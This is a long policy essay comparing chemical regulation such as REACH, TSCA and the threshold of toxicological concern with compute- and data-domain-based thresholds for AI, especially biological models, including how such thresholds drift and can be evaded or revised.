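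Bergeson & Campbell report that environmental and labor groups have challenged the rule in court, arguing that the new procedures don't meet the law's requirements for transparency and risk assessment. The case was still pending in mid-2026 (Beveridge & Diamond, *TSCA Mid-Year Update*, 2026). For other chemicals, the exemption has become easier to get. EPA (2025) reported increasing its risk assessments from 15 a month to 53. A Senate discussion draft would write a modified version of the exemption into the statute (Arnold & Porter, 2026).

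### Counting firm by firm in Europe

REACH counts tonnage separately for each firm, so a corporate group that makes 120 tonnes of a substance could drop from the 100-tonne band to the 10-tonne band by dividing production equally between two subsidiaries.

Firms in different volume bands often register the same substance. In the European Commission's 2020 review, 38% of the substances registered at 1 to 10 tonnes also had a registration at a higher volume. Most of these firms are presumably independent businesses, so the overlap isn't evidence of deliberate splitting. Joint registration partly addresses the problem, because a large producer's studies go into a dossier that also covers small producers. It doesn't help when many firms make a substance but none makes it in large quantities.

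REACH applies lighter rules to chemicals registered as transported intermediates, which one site makes and another turns into something else. At 500 tonnes a year, a manufacturer using this category normally does not have to do a 90-day animal study or meet many other requirements. To prevent abuse, the firm must confirm strict controls at both sites. Checking that claim requires finding out what happens inside both factories, so the number of registered intermediates is weak evidence of how many actually qualify.

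### What "primarily" leaves open

The AI rules that treat biology differently have similar weak points, and the lack of documented avoidance is only weak evidence that developers don't exploit them. The 2023 US executive order was in force for less than fifteen months, its biological threshold covered almost no American developer, and developers who crossed it only had to report. A regulator that receives reports only from developers above a threshold would also struggle to detect those deliberately staying below it.

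The executive order did not define "primarily" in its phrase "primarily biological sequence data", which the Treasury reused in its investment rule. The word most naturally means more than half, but the biological share of a dataset depends on the unit counted. A dataset with 3 trillion letters of DNA, each a separate token, and 2 trillion tokens of English, at about four letters each, is 60% biological by tokens but 27% by letters.

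A clear definition would fix that problem but leave a larger one, because a developer could avoid the biological threshold by adding text to the training data. A model trained only on biological sequences with 4 × 10^23 FLOP is at four times the order's biological threshold and has to be reported. If the developer added slightly more text than there are sequences and kept the model the same size, training compute would rise to just over 8 × 10^23 FLOP, but the biological share would fall below half and the relevant threshold would become 10^26 FLOP. The second model would not have to be reported, even though it learned from all the same sequences and used about twice the compute.

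This is the mixture exemption again, with a test of concentration where the concern is about amount. EPA's remedy for PFAS was to count the amount at any concentration. The equivalent for AI would be to count only the compute spent on biological data:

C_bio ≈ 6 × P × D_bio

P is the number of parameters and D_bio the number of biological tokens. The result is 4 × 10^23 FLOP for both models, so adding text no longer helps a developer avoid the threshold. But a general-purpose model trained with 10^25 FLOP would reach the biological threshold if just 1% of its tokens were biological. Many developers of large text models might then have to report, just as EPA expected hundreds of extra PFAS reports.

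Developers have good reasons to combine text with biological sequences, such as letting biologists ask questions in ordinary language, so a mixed dataset is not in itself a sign of avoidance. The language condition in the EU's guidelines also gives developers a reason not to add text, because a model that leaves the American category this way could enter the European one.

### Successive stages and related models

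The executive order applied to "any model" trained with more than a given amount of compute, without saying whether earlier stages of training counted. If a developer uses 9 × 10^22 FLOP on a base model and the same again on a second stage, each stage is below the 10^23 threshold, but the finished model took 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. This resembles dividing tonnage between two subsidiaries, and the remedy is to add the quantities together, as some AI laws already do. The EU's AI Act refers to the cumulative compute used for training, and California's SB 53 counts the original run together with later fine-tuning.

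Adding up training compute is harder when different developers run different stages. A developer who adapts someone else's model, as many in biology do, may not know the total. REACH's joint dossiers address a similar problem by having firms share data, but they rely on every firm already being registered.

A developer could also split a job among several related models, each trained with less compute than the threshold. The closest remedy in chemical regulation is EPA's proposal to count similar PFAS together. EPA can group PFAS by structure, but no AI law has an agreed test for when two models are similar enough to count as one.

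### Labeling a mixed dataset

All of these sums require someone to decide which data are biological. A scientific paper may print a protein sequence in its text, and a file describing a protein's shape usually includes its sequence. If the label applies to a whole dataset, a developer can honestly call a collection of such papers or files something other than biological data. EPA's 2024 rule avoids this problem for PFAS by relying on a substance's structure, impurities and breakdown products, whatever the manufacturer calls it. A definition of biological data could likewise depend on a file's content, not its name or source.

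Developers who buy mixed datasets may not know what is in them. EPA dealt with a similar problem by requiring suppliers to tell their customers about PFAS in their products. REACH's rule for intermediates suggests a further safeguard, since anyone who claims the lighter treatment must be able to confirm that the conditions for it are met. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer who could not document a dataset's composition would face the lower threshold.

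### Does staying below the line cost capability?

Heim and Koessler point out that cutting compute also cuts capability. This is a good reply to worries about avoidance when a single threshold covers all data and training methods stay the same, because the developer has then made a real reduction, like a factory that uses less solvent.

Developers can try to stay below a threshold by splitting compute. Two separate models with half the compute each will usually be less capable than one model with all of it. But a second stage of training builds on what the model learned in the first, so if a rule counts the stages separately, a developer can stay below the threshold without losing capability.

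The reply fails for a domain label. In the example above, the developer escaped the biological threshold by adding compute, without removing any biological data. The extra text is not a reliable safeguard. It might make the model worse at biology, since the same parameters have to store both the text and the biological data, or it might make the model more useful to non-specialists.

At the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed, the additional 4 × 10^23 FLOP would cost the developer about $280,000. Few developers would pay that to avoid sending the government a report. They have a stronger motive under the Treasury rule, because between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, whether Americans may invest in the business can depend on the biological label.

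## How are thresholds revised, and does the technology outrun them?

Legislatures rarely revise the thresholds they write into statutes, while an agency with the power to change a number can do so within a year. Chemical thresholds can still work after many years without revision, because a tonne of a given solvent is as toxic now as it was in 2006. Compute thresholds go out of date much faster. If training methods become six times as efficient each year, two years after a law sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a developer can stay below it while training a model that would have taken up to 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP when the threshold was set.

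### The REACH revision that never came

REACH's tonnage bands date from 2006 and are in the main articles of the regulation. The European Commission has to propose any change to them, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree to it. The lists of tests for each band are in annexes, which the Commission can amend through a committee of national officials (comitology). The Commission can therefore change what a firm has to do at 10 tonnes much more easily than it can change the 10-tonne threshold.

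The US Congress left more room for revision in the Toxics Release Inventory. It set the ordinary thresholds of 25,000 and 10,000 pounds in the 1986 statute but let EPA choose a different one for a particular chemical, as long as reports would still cover a substantial majority of that chemical's releases. EPA used this power in 1999 to lower the thresholds for persistent chemicals.

In October 2020 the European Commission promised a wider revision of REACH. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background paper for environment ministers, lists the revision's aims, including better registration dossiers, simpler procedures for restricting substances and tighter control of imports. The Commission postponed its proposal several times. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the case for planned laws, rejected the first version on September 26, 2025. EU leaders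 called for a revision that October to make the chemical industry more competitive, and the Council repeated the call in December. On April 27, 2026, Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission had dropped the plan.

Roswall's main reason for setting aside the revision, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), was that firms needed legal certainty and predictability. The Council's paper describes an industry struggling with expensive energy and raw materials, and with foreign competitors that ignore EU requirements. The foreign competition is a weak reason for dropping the revision, which was partly meant to address it. In the 2025 inspections that found unregistered substances in imported mixtures, inspectors also found that 16% of the restricted substances they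 checked broke the rules.

Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026) reports that Cefic and VCI, the European and German chemical industry associations, supported the decision and that civil society groups opposed it. One of these groups, Corporate Europe Observatory, had counted 93 meetings between Commission members and industry and 14 with civil society. The count is good evidence of unequal access but not of what led to the decision, because Germany and other member states were also pressing the Commission.

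The Commission now plans to simplify REACH through comitology. National Law Review expects this to rule out registration for polymers but still let the Commission demand more safety data in the lowest tonnage bands. Such a change could be substantial, for example if it required firms to screen for reproductive effects below ten tonnes, where many hazardous substances probably go unnoticed.

### The share of dossiers checked

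The Commission had more success with a number that REACH allowed it to change by committee. The law originally required ECHA to check at least 5% of the registration dossiers in each tonnage band. In June 2019, after reviews had found that about a third of dossiers did not fully comply, the Commission proposed raising the minimum to 20% (European Commission, *Chemicals*, 2019). It adopted the change ten months later, in April 2020. ECHA had until the end of 2023 to reach 20% for substances above 100 tonnes a year, and has until the end of 2027 for the rest.

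By the end of 2025 ECHA had checked 23.5% of all dossiers. The minimum applies to each band separately, so some bands may be below it. Still, the change clearly had an effect, and it probably met less resistance because it gave most of the new work to ECHA and left firms' legal duties as they were.

### Revisions in Japan and South Korea

Japan revised a threshold in its chemicals law by changing what it measures. A firm could avoid most testing of a new substance if it made or imported no more than 1 tonne a year, but the same limit also applied to the national total. If several firms wanted to make the same substance, the government had to cut their allowances to keep the total within a tonne. Since January 2019, the national limit has applied to estimated emissions instead. The government calculates these by multiplying each firm's volume by the share likely to escape into the environment,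 given the intended use.

Suppose three firms each make 0.9 tonnes of the same chemical for a use with an emission factor of 0.1. National production is 2.7 tonnes, which would have exceeded the old limit, but estimated emissions are only 0.27 tonnes. Each firm still has its own limit of 1 tonne. The new measure should follow exposure more closely, for the same reason that information on use improved the predictions in EPA's ExpoCast studies. But the government now has to depend on what firms declare about use, which is harder to verify than tonnage.

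South Korea raised its threshold for registering new chemical substances but still measures it in tonnes per year. From January 1, 2025, a firm has to register a new substance only if it makes or imports at least 1 tonne a year, up from 0.1 tonnes. Below that level, it only has to notify the government, and notification requires much less data. The change brought South Korea into line with the EU's one-tonne minimum and reduced costs for industry, but it was not based on any finding that new substances were safer than previously thought.

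### Who can change a compute threshold

AI laws vary as much as chemical laws in how easily someone can change their numbers.

| Threshold | Who can change it | How |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose status | European Commission | New guidelines |
| EU, 10^25 FLOP for systemic risk | European Commission | Delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block |
| South Korea, 10^26 FLOP | National government | New decree |
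| US Treasury, 10^25 FLOP, or 10^24 for biology | Treasury | New rule, normally after public comment |
| California, 10^26 FLOP | State legislature | New statute |

The Commission can change the AI Act's 10^25 threshold by delegated act, a measure that changes limited parts of a law without the full legislative procedure. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The Act lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change. The Commission can also use delegated acts to update the criteria in Annex XIII. It could probably add a threshold for biological models that way, but it would apply only to models that count as general-purpose.

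By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 and recommend changes, but only the legislature can adopt them. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, more than two years after the governor signed SB 53.

Regulators do not always use their power to revise thresholds. The US Commerce Department never replaced the interim thresholds in the 2023 executive order, and the European Commission had not changed the 10^25 threshold by July 2026. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that thresholds based on a model's characteristics may quickly become outdated and may be difficult to update, even for a body with the authority to do so.

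In its comments on the draft California report, the legal think tank LawAI suggested that lawmakers keep thresholds current by stating a threshold's purpose in the law, requiring periodic reviews, and assigning updates to a capable body with enough information and expertise. Stating the purpose matters because two reasonable purposes can require changes in opposite directions. A threshold meant to catch every model capable of a certain harm should fall as training becomes more efficient, but one meant to catch only the few most advanced models may have to rise as more developers can afford large training runs.

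### How far a fixed threshold drifts

Algorithmic progress lets a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a threshold T₀ would have to fall after t years to

T = T₀ / g^t

to catch models of the same capability. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated g at about 6. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers had estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved roughly every eight months, which is a little under threefold a year. The table uses both estimates, along with a hypothetical tenfold rate.

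| Efficiency gain per year | Drift in two years | Compute that then matches an original 10^26 FLOP | Time to drift tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | 8-fold | 1.3 × 10^25 | 27 months |
| 6-fold | 36-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 100-fold | 10^24 | 12 months |

If a threshold drifts sixfold a year, a regulator who reviews it annually will be up to a factor of six behind. At that rate, California's 10^26 threshold would drift more than fiftyfold between September 2025, when the governor signed SB 53, and January 2028. As a threshold drifts, it misses more dangerous models. It can also produce more false alarms over the same period, because cheaper chips let more developers exceed it and some of their models will be harmless.

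These estimates are rough. They describe average performance on benchmarks, and a dangerous ability may not follow the average. They also do not show how long the trend will last. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued in December 2026 that progress could speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not get much larger. The Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) summarizes his statement.

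### Frontier models below 10^26

McCandlish was commenting on a disclosure that Anthropic made on December 4, 2026. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took far less. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute and that much of the recent improvement in AI came from better algorithms.

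Leading developers usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons, so this is unusually direct evidence that the 10^26 threshold can miss very capable models. The figures also appear complete. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, notes that Anthropic later clarified that they include reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and follow instructions. Accounting for that stage would therefore not push the models over the threshold.

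In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that the word "most" in the disclosure allows for the possibility that Anthropic's strongest models, such as Claude Fable 5, used more than 10^26 FLOP. He assumes 3 × 10^26 FLOP for that model in his own calculations, but this is a guess. If any Claude model exceeded 10^26, Anthropic would be a frontier developer under California's law, although the duties attached to each frontier model would not apply to its models below the threshold.

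McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, outside the scope of regulation. He concluded that regulators should also consider what models can do and how quickly AI is accelerating research.

One alternative is to measure a model's pretraining loss, its error at predicting text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on common limits based partly on loss. Such a limit would not become outdated as pretraining became more efficient, because a more efficient method would reach it with less compute. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss can differ in what they can do. Loss on text also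 cannot be compared with loss on DNA, so biological models would need separate limits.

### The dispute over a federal threshold of 10^25

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called 10^26 FLOP an "acceptable starting point" but warned that this threshold might miss some powerful models. In June 2026 it proposed a lower threshold for federal law. Its *Advanced AI Framework* would impose duties on developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Anthropic, 2026). An agency would review these criteria at least once a year, and lawmakers might later add a threshold based on capability.

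*The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* describes a rival draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which has a similar revenue test but a threshold of 10^26. For a large company, the difference between the two proposals matters only for models between 10^25 and 10^26. Many of Anthropic's models are probably in that range. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

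David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower threshold. In October 2026, after a draft bill based on Anthropic's proposal leaked, he wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30 he argued that 10^25 FLOP was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 used for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Smaller firms would then have to pay for safeguards meant for the most advanced systems, and large firms could absorb those costs more easily.

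Sacks is right that many more developers can afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP, at about $7 million in 2024 prices, than one of 10^26. But Anthropic's framework would not cover a small company on compute alone. A startup with $20 million in AI revenue and $100 million in research spending would be exempt however large its model was. More firms will pass the financial tests as the industry grows, since the framework adjusts the $500 million threshold only for inflation. This partly supports "eventually", but "most of Silicon Valley" seems a large exaggeration for any bill that keeps those tests.

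Anthropic's disclosure four days later also weakened the comparison with 10^27. If some frontier models took less than 10^26 FLOP, then 10^25 is less than a factor of ten below them. Even if the gap were a factor of a hundred, algorithmic progress at sixfold a year would cover it in about two and a half years, so by mid-2029 a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could match one that takes 10^27 today. Sacks judges the threshold by whether it isolates today's frontier, while Anthropic wants it to include models that may be dangerous. Given the evidence about efficiency, the lower number serves Anthropic's purpose better.

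It would not do so for long. At the same sixfold rate, by autumn 2027 10^25 would produce the capability that took 10^26 in June 2026. How easily the threshold can be revised therefore matters at least as much as its starting value.

People who favor stricter rules have criticized the leaked bill on this point. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it "remarkably rigid". The bill would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and it would override state laws on frontier AI, leaving Congress as the only source of stronger rules. Hashim's complaint concerns standards rather than the compute threshold, but a threshold that only Congress could change would have the same weakness. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft translated the framework into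 legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes his statement and finds it inadequate.

### Do biological models drift at the same rate?

The estimates of roughly threefold and sixfold progress a year come from general-purpose models, and there seems to be no comparable estimate for biological models, which may progress more slowly. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little in small training runs and more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a design saves about 10% of compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. Most biological models with known compute used less than 10^24 FLOP, so they may benefit less from methods developed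 for large text models.

Better data and training methods seem to have made some biological models more efficient, as the comparison of ESM2 with the older ProtBERT suggested. But comparing a few models isn't enough to calculate a yearly rate of improvement.

A more basic problem is that efficiency has a clear meaning only if more compute reliably produces more capability. On ProteinGym, the largest version of ESM2 did no better than one trained with a tenth of the compute. That tenfold reduction didn't come from a better algorithm, so a regulator who treated it as algorithmic progress would lower the threshold for the wrong reason.

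Biological risk may also change in jumps. A laboratory could release a large new dataset on how viruses infect cells, and small models trained on it might soon do things that much larger ones could not. A better general-purpose model could make an existing biological tool usable by far more people. Neither event would show up in an average rate of algorithmic progress, so a yearly adjustment of the biological threshold could be too large for several years and then far too small.

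### Revising two thresholds

Suppose a law starts with the executive order's two thresholds, 10^26 for general models and 10^23 for biological ones, and the regulator wants each to keep covering models at the same level of capability. The table shows what the thresholds should be after two years if efficiency grows sixfold a year for general models and at various rates for biological ones.

| Yearly gain for biological models | General threshold (FLOP) | Biological threshold (FLOP) | Ratio |
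|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^22 | 110 to 1 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 1,000 to 1 |
| 10-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 10^21 | 2,800 to 1 |

The simplest way to update both thresholds would be to fix the biological one at a thousandth of the general one, so that a single decision changes both. This works only if the two kinds of model improve at the same rate. If biological models improve twofold a year, the regulator would set their threshold at 2.8 × 10^21, about nine times too low. That threshold would cover even ProtBERT and needlessly bring in many academic laboratories.

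If the regulator instead revises the thresholds separately, it needs evidence and expertise in both fields. Laws like SB 53 are partly meant to supply such evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the California law as a way to learn more about AI risks before deciding on further policy. However, under a compute threshold, only developers above it report. In biology these would be the few developers with the largest models, while the case for lowering the threshold depends on what smaller models can do. The regulator would have to get that information another way, for example by testing a sample of small models itself.

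Separate thresholds for different domains can also make revision easier. European and US regulators relaxed the limits for many nitrosamines in 2023 without changing the limits for other chemicals that may damage DNA. If a regulator with a single compute threshold discovered that small biological models were dangerous, it could respond only by lowering the threshold for everyone, and every developer of a text model above the new threshold would have a reason to object. A regulator with a separate biological threshold could change that one alone, which would affect far fewer firms.

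Whether that happens depends on who can revise the thresholds. Respondents to the Treasury's request for comments on its investment rule already disagreed about the biological threshold, and each new threshold gives interested groups something else to contest. If the California legislature added a biological threshold to SB 53 without delegating the power to change it, every revision would require another statute, and the Department of Technology would need staff who can assess protein models as well as language models.

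## Where does the comparison between chemicals and training data fail?

The comparison fails most clearly on exposure and evidence. A firm must make more of a chemical to expose more people to it, while a developer can copy a trained model without training it again. Toxicologists have test results for hundreds of chemicals in some classes, but AI researchers have observed almost no cases of serious harm. Most of the differences weaken the case for domain-specific thresholds, but the severity of a possible pandemic strengthens the case for a stricter rule in biology.

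### Published comparisons

Researchers who look to other industries for lessons on AI safety have mostly overlooked chemicals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) names nuclear power, civil aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance as the usual sources. Yet *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) ranked EPA first among the US federal agencies it scored on traits that an AI regulator might need, such as expert staff and enforcement against large companies. EPA scored 1 on a combined scale from 0 to 1, and the Federal Reserve came second with 0.54. The scores help identify agencies worth studying but don't show whether their rules would suit AI.

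*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to linking chemical law with domain-specific thresholds. It cites REACH and its one-tonne minimum as a precedent for a national register of AI models. The register in its example would cover any model above 10^26 FLOP. It would also cover any model above 10^23 FLOP that was trained mainly on data from a high-risk field, such as chemical weapons, biology, nuclear technology or cybersecurity, or that had shown dangerous capabilities in such a field. The lower threshold comes from the 2023 executive order, not from REACH, and the paper extends it from biology to all the high-risk fields.

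Other comparisons are looser. The blog post *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, a self-described thought experiment, suggests applying REACH's registration and shared testing to AI uses such as facial recognition. The Berkman Klein Center (2020) reports that its director, Jonathan Zittrain, compared badly designed health care AI to asbestos, whose harms took decades to appear. An essay in Just Security compares AI to plastics, because both are hard to escape once they are everywhere.

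None of these works examines whether a data domain resembles a structural class of chemicals, so the point-by-point comparison below is mostly inference from the evidence on each side.

### A fixed molecule and a changeable model

NDMA, the nitrosamine that contaminated valsartan, is the same molecule in every factory, so a cancer study on one sample applies to all of it. A model's hazard depends on its data, its training method and what people do to it later. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay comparing AI with PFAS, acknowledges this limit to its analogy, noting that the set of chemicals is reasonably finite, while the number of models keeps growing and minor changes can alter their safety.

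Models trained on the same biological data can differ enormously in performance. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares a very large general-purpose model for science with a specialized model trained on the same underlying biological dataset. The general model scored 78.14 on a protein fluorescence task and 72.70 on a protein function task, while the specialized model scored 2.57 and 19.79. The general model was also larger, had stronger general reasoning, and learned from a more fluently worded version of the data, so the comparison does not isolate a cause. But a regulator who knew only which biological data the two models had learned from could not have predicted the gap.

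Developers can also use later training to give a text model some biological skill, but not necessarily broad skill. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) describes experiments in which two small language models received extra training on DNA and RNA tasks. With more compute, the models kept improving on tasks like those in the training data, but their scores on unfamiliar tasks peaked early and then fell.

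These changes make it hard to decide what counts as one model. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer register different strengths of the same active ingredient together. McKernon and colleagues want similar "families" for AI, but they note that GPT-3 was originally eight models, the largest roughly a thousand times the size of the smallest, and later included at least fifty. They would require a developer to submit a full new entry if a version exceeded the family's previous maximum in size, compute or data by, say, 20%. Fine-tuning adds too little compute to pass that threshold. They would also require a new entry for dangerous capabilities, but acknowledge that reliable tests for these did not yet exist.

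This difference weakens the case for domain-specific thresholds, because a label that fits a model at the end of training may not fit it a month later. Chemical categories are not perfectly stable either, since lead has a separate reporting threshold when it is in brass. But altering a molecule creates a different substance with its own registration duties, whereas the law may treat a fine-tuned model as the same model.

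### Tonnes and copies

Training compute tracks exposure less closely than chemical tonnage does. If a firm sells 5 tonnes of a solvent a year to 1,000 customers, it has to make 15 tonnes to supply 3,000 customers at the same rate. That takes it past REACH's ten-tonne threshold and into heavier duties, so the duties grow roughly with exposure. A developer who trains a model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP and publishes the weights can go from 1,000 users to a million without using any more training compute.

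Training compute is therefore closer to a measure of hazard than of exposure. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, show what measuring exposure to AI would involve. They borrow a distinction from air pollution research between personal exposure, such as asking a chatbot for medical advice, and ambient exposure, such as having an insurer's algorithm decide a claim. A single update can change the exposure of millions of people wherever they live. Unlike pollution, AI can also improve people's health, so more exposure is not necessarily worse. The framework is meant for public health, not weapons, but a regulator worried about weapons would still need to know who can use a model.

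*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing thresholds for misuse on expected harm, estimated from a model's capability and the conditions under which people can use it. These two factors correspond fairly well to hazard and exposure, and neither is a data domain.

Published weights are more like chemicals that never break down. Developers can withdraw an online service, but as McKernon and colleagues point out, they cannot control an open model after release. EPA set lower thresholds for persistent chemicals partly because each year's releases add to what is already in the environment. The same reasoning supports a lower compute threshold for models whose developers intend to publish the weights. It supports a lower threshold for biological models only because most of their developers publish the weights. A rule based on whether the weights will be published would address the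 concern directly and also cover open text models.

### Many models, few tests of harm

There are many AI models to study, including more than 1,100 biological tools in RAND's index alone, but tests of the harm they could do are lacking. When Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, they knew of no published third-party biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. McKernon and colleagues observed in 2024 that frontier models had not yet caused major harm. Regulators therefore have no outcomes from which to calculate a threshold.

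The TTC's class limits depend on the most toxic 5% of each class. If researchers test n members of a class at random, the chance that none are in this group is 0.95^n. The table applies the formula to two of the Cramer classes and to a hypothetical program that tests 60 AI models.

| Sample | Number tested | Chance of including none of the most dangerous 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Class III chemicals | 448 | Practically zero |
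| 60 AI models, treated as one group | 60 | 5% |
| Class II chemicals | 28 | 24% |
| 60 AI models, split equally among five domains | 12 per domain | 54% |

Splitting the models by domain therefore leaves little evidence for each domain. Treating them as one group only partly solves this, because a group made up mostly of text models would reveal little about protein models. The evidence is also weaker than the formula suggests, because many biological models are adaptations of the same few originals, and ten models built on ESM2 provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

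This weakens the case for any threshold meant to mark where danger begins in a particular domain. A legislature could still set a lower threshold for biology as a precaution, but it could not justify that number the way toxicologists justify 90 micrograms.

### Ordinary toxicity and rare catastrophe

The TTC is meant for small, repeated doses of ordinary toxicants. Being too lenient for about 5% of a class is acceptable because even those chemicals keep some safety margin. But if 1,000 models fell below a compute threshold and 5% of them could help someone start a pandemic, 50 dangerous models would escape review, and using the 1st percentile would still leave ten unreviewed.

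Toxicologists can also divide a dose by 100 for safety, which is difficult to do with compute. Dividing a threshold of 10^23 FLOP by 100 gives 10^21 FLOP, which would cover many academic projects and still miss the smallest tools.

For chemicals that may damage DNA, the TTC accepts a one-in-a-million risk of cancer. If 300 million people each faced that risk, about 300 would develop cancer, at different times and places. A one-in-a-million chance of an event that kills all 300 million has the same expected toll, but few governments would consider the two equally acceptable. The second kind of risk is also harder to estimate. Kolt (2024) calls such risks "algorithmic black swans" and argues that they are hard to predict because larger models and datasets can bring new abilities without warning.

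Pannu and colleagues recommend that tests of biological models begin with abilities that could lead to pandemics. They acknowledge that this departs from ordinary biosafety practice, which focuses more on smaller, more common accidents. Their priority strengthens the case for treating biology differently, because even if a protein model were no more likely than a coding model to contribute to harm, overlooking it could lead to far more deaths. A regulator could therefore reasonably accept more false alarms in biology. This supports closer scrutiny of biological models, but it doesn't show that compute is the right way to choose which ones to scrutinize.

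Laws on chemical accidents, such as Seveso III, are a better precedent here than the TTC because they were written for rare disasters. It is less clear how well chemical regulators handle such risks in general. Anderson-Samways and colleagues interviewed experts who said that many EPA rules deal with highly uncertain or infrequent risks. But the team had to discard its measure of how much agencies focus on rare catastrophes because it could not get valid results.

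Some AI harms do resemble chronic poisoning. The essay on forever chemicals cites hiring software that consistently ranks certain applicants lower. Methods from toxicology may suit harms like this better. But a ranking program can cause them with very little training compute, so a compute threshold would probably miss it.

### When a model's abilities don't match its label

A general-purpose model can learn biology from research papers and computer code without being trained primarily on biological sequences. By SecureBio's measures, the best such models now outperform human experts, yet a rule based on the main data domain would still classify them as text models. LawAI calls the wider problem "governance misspecification", where a legal rule relies on a proxy that fails.

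A general-purpose model can also use a biological model as a tool. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models as agents that could browse the web, run software and carry out several steps on their own. Many scored about 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, though all did worse on questions set in a realistic research scenario. The agents could operate two specialized tools, one of them ESM3, but most did so inconsistently. Some refused, especially when a task involved viral proteins. Giving the agents more biological detail did not reliably help.

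These tasks show that a text model can gain abilities from another data domain without any change to its own training data or compute. The tasks were simple, however, and do not show that an agent can guide a novice through a dangerous project. The Frontier Model Forum warns that agents might also help people restore abilities that a tool's developer had filtered out, or find another tool without the same safeguards. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) concludes that governments should regulate the whole system, including the software, laboratory equipment and people around a model.

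The domain of a model's training data still matters. *AI for Biologists* (2026) points out that an agent can get from a biological model only what that model learned. If Evo 2 learned almost nothing about viruses that infect humans, it cannot give an agent that knowledge. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that purpose-built tools still outperform large foundation models on specific tasks. *Intern-S1-Pro* found the opposite on its own tasks, so the advantage seems to vary.

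On balance, the blurring of data domains weakens the case for domain-specific thresholds. A model labeled "text" may now have biological ability, although the label on a specialized tool still gives some idea of what the tool can contribute.

### The same trouble with mixtures

Chemical regulators have a similar, unsolved problem with mixtures. REACH collects safety data on each substance separately, so two complete dossiers may contain nothing about what the substances do together.

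Seveso III does add up different hazards on one site. Its method would not help much with AI. Suppose a language model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP operates a protein tool trained with 10^21, and the thresholds are the executive order's 10^26 and 10^23. The sum is

(5 × 10^25) / 10^26 + 10^21 / 10^23 = 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.51

The total is far below 1, and the tool adds almost nothing to it, no matter how many more people can now use the tool with the language model's help.

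The comparison also fails because a warehouse operator knows which chemicals are in the building, while nobody has equivalent knowledge of which AI systems will be combined. The developer of a protein tool may not know which AI agents will use it, and the combination may not exist until years after training.

### What carries over

The argument for a cheap first filter holds if full testing is expensive and the cheap measure carries some information about risk, whether or not models resemble molecules. Heim and Koessler defend using training compute as a filter on those grounds. A regulator could add data domain to the filter where it can be established cheaply, as with a model trained only on proteins.

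A filter also needs exclusions for cases where it is known to fail. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) proposes oversight for a narrow class of "advanced chemical models", which may be a counterpart to the TTC's cohort of concern. The class could include models trained on especially sensitive chemical data that is not widely accessible, while low-risk research models would be exempt. Like the cohort, this class would depend on a specific feature that experts already have reason to fear, not on a whole field.

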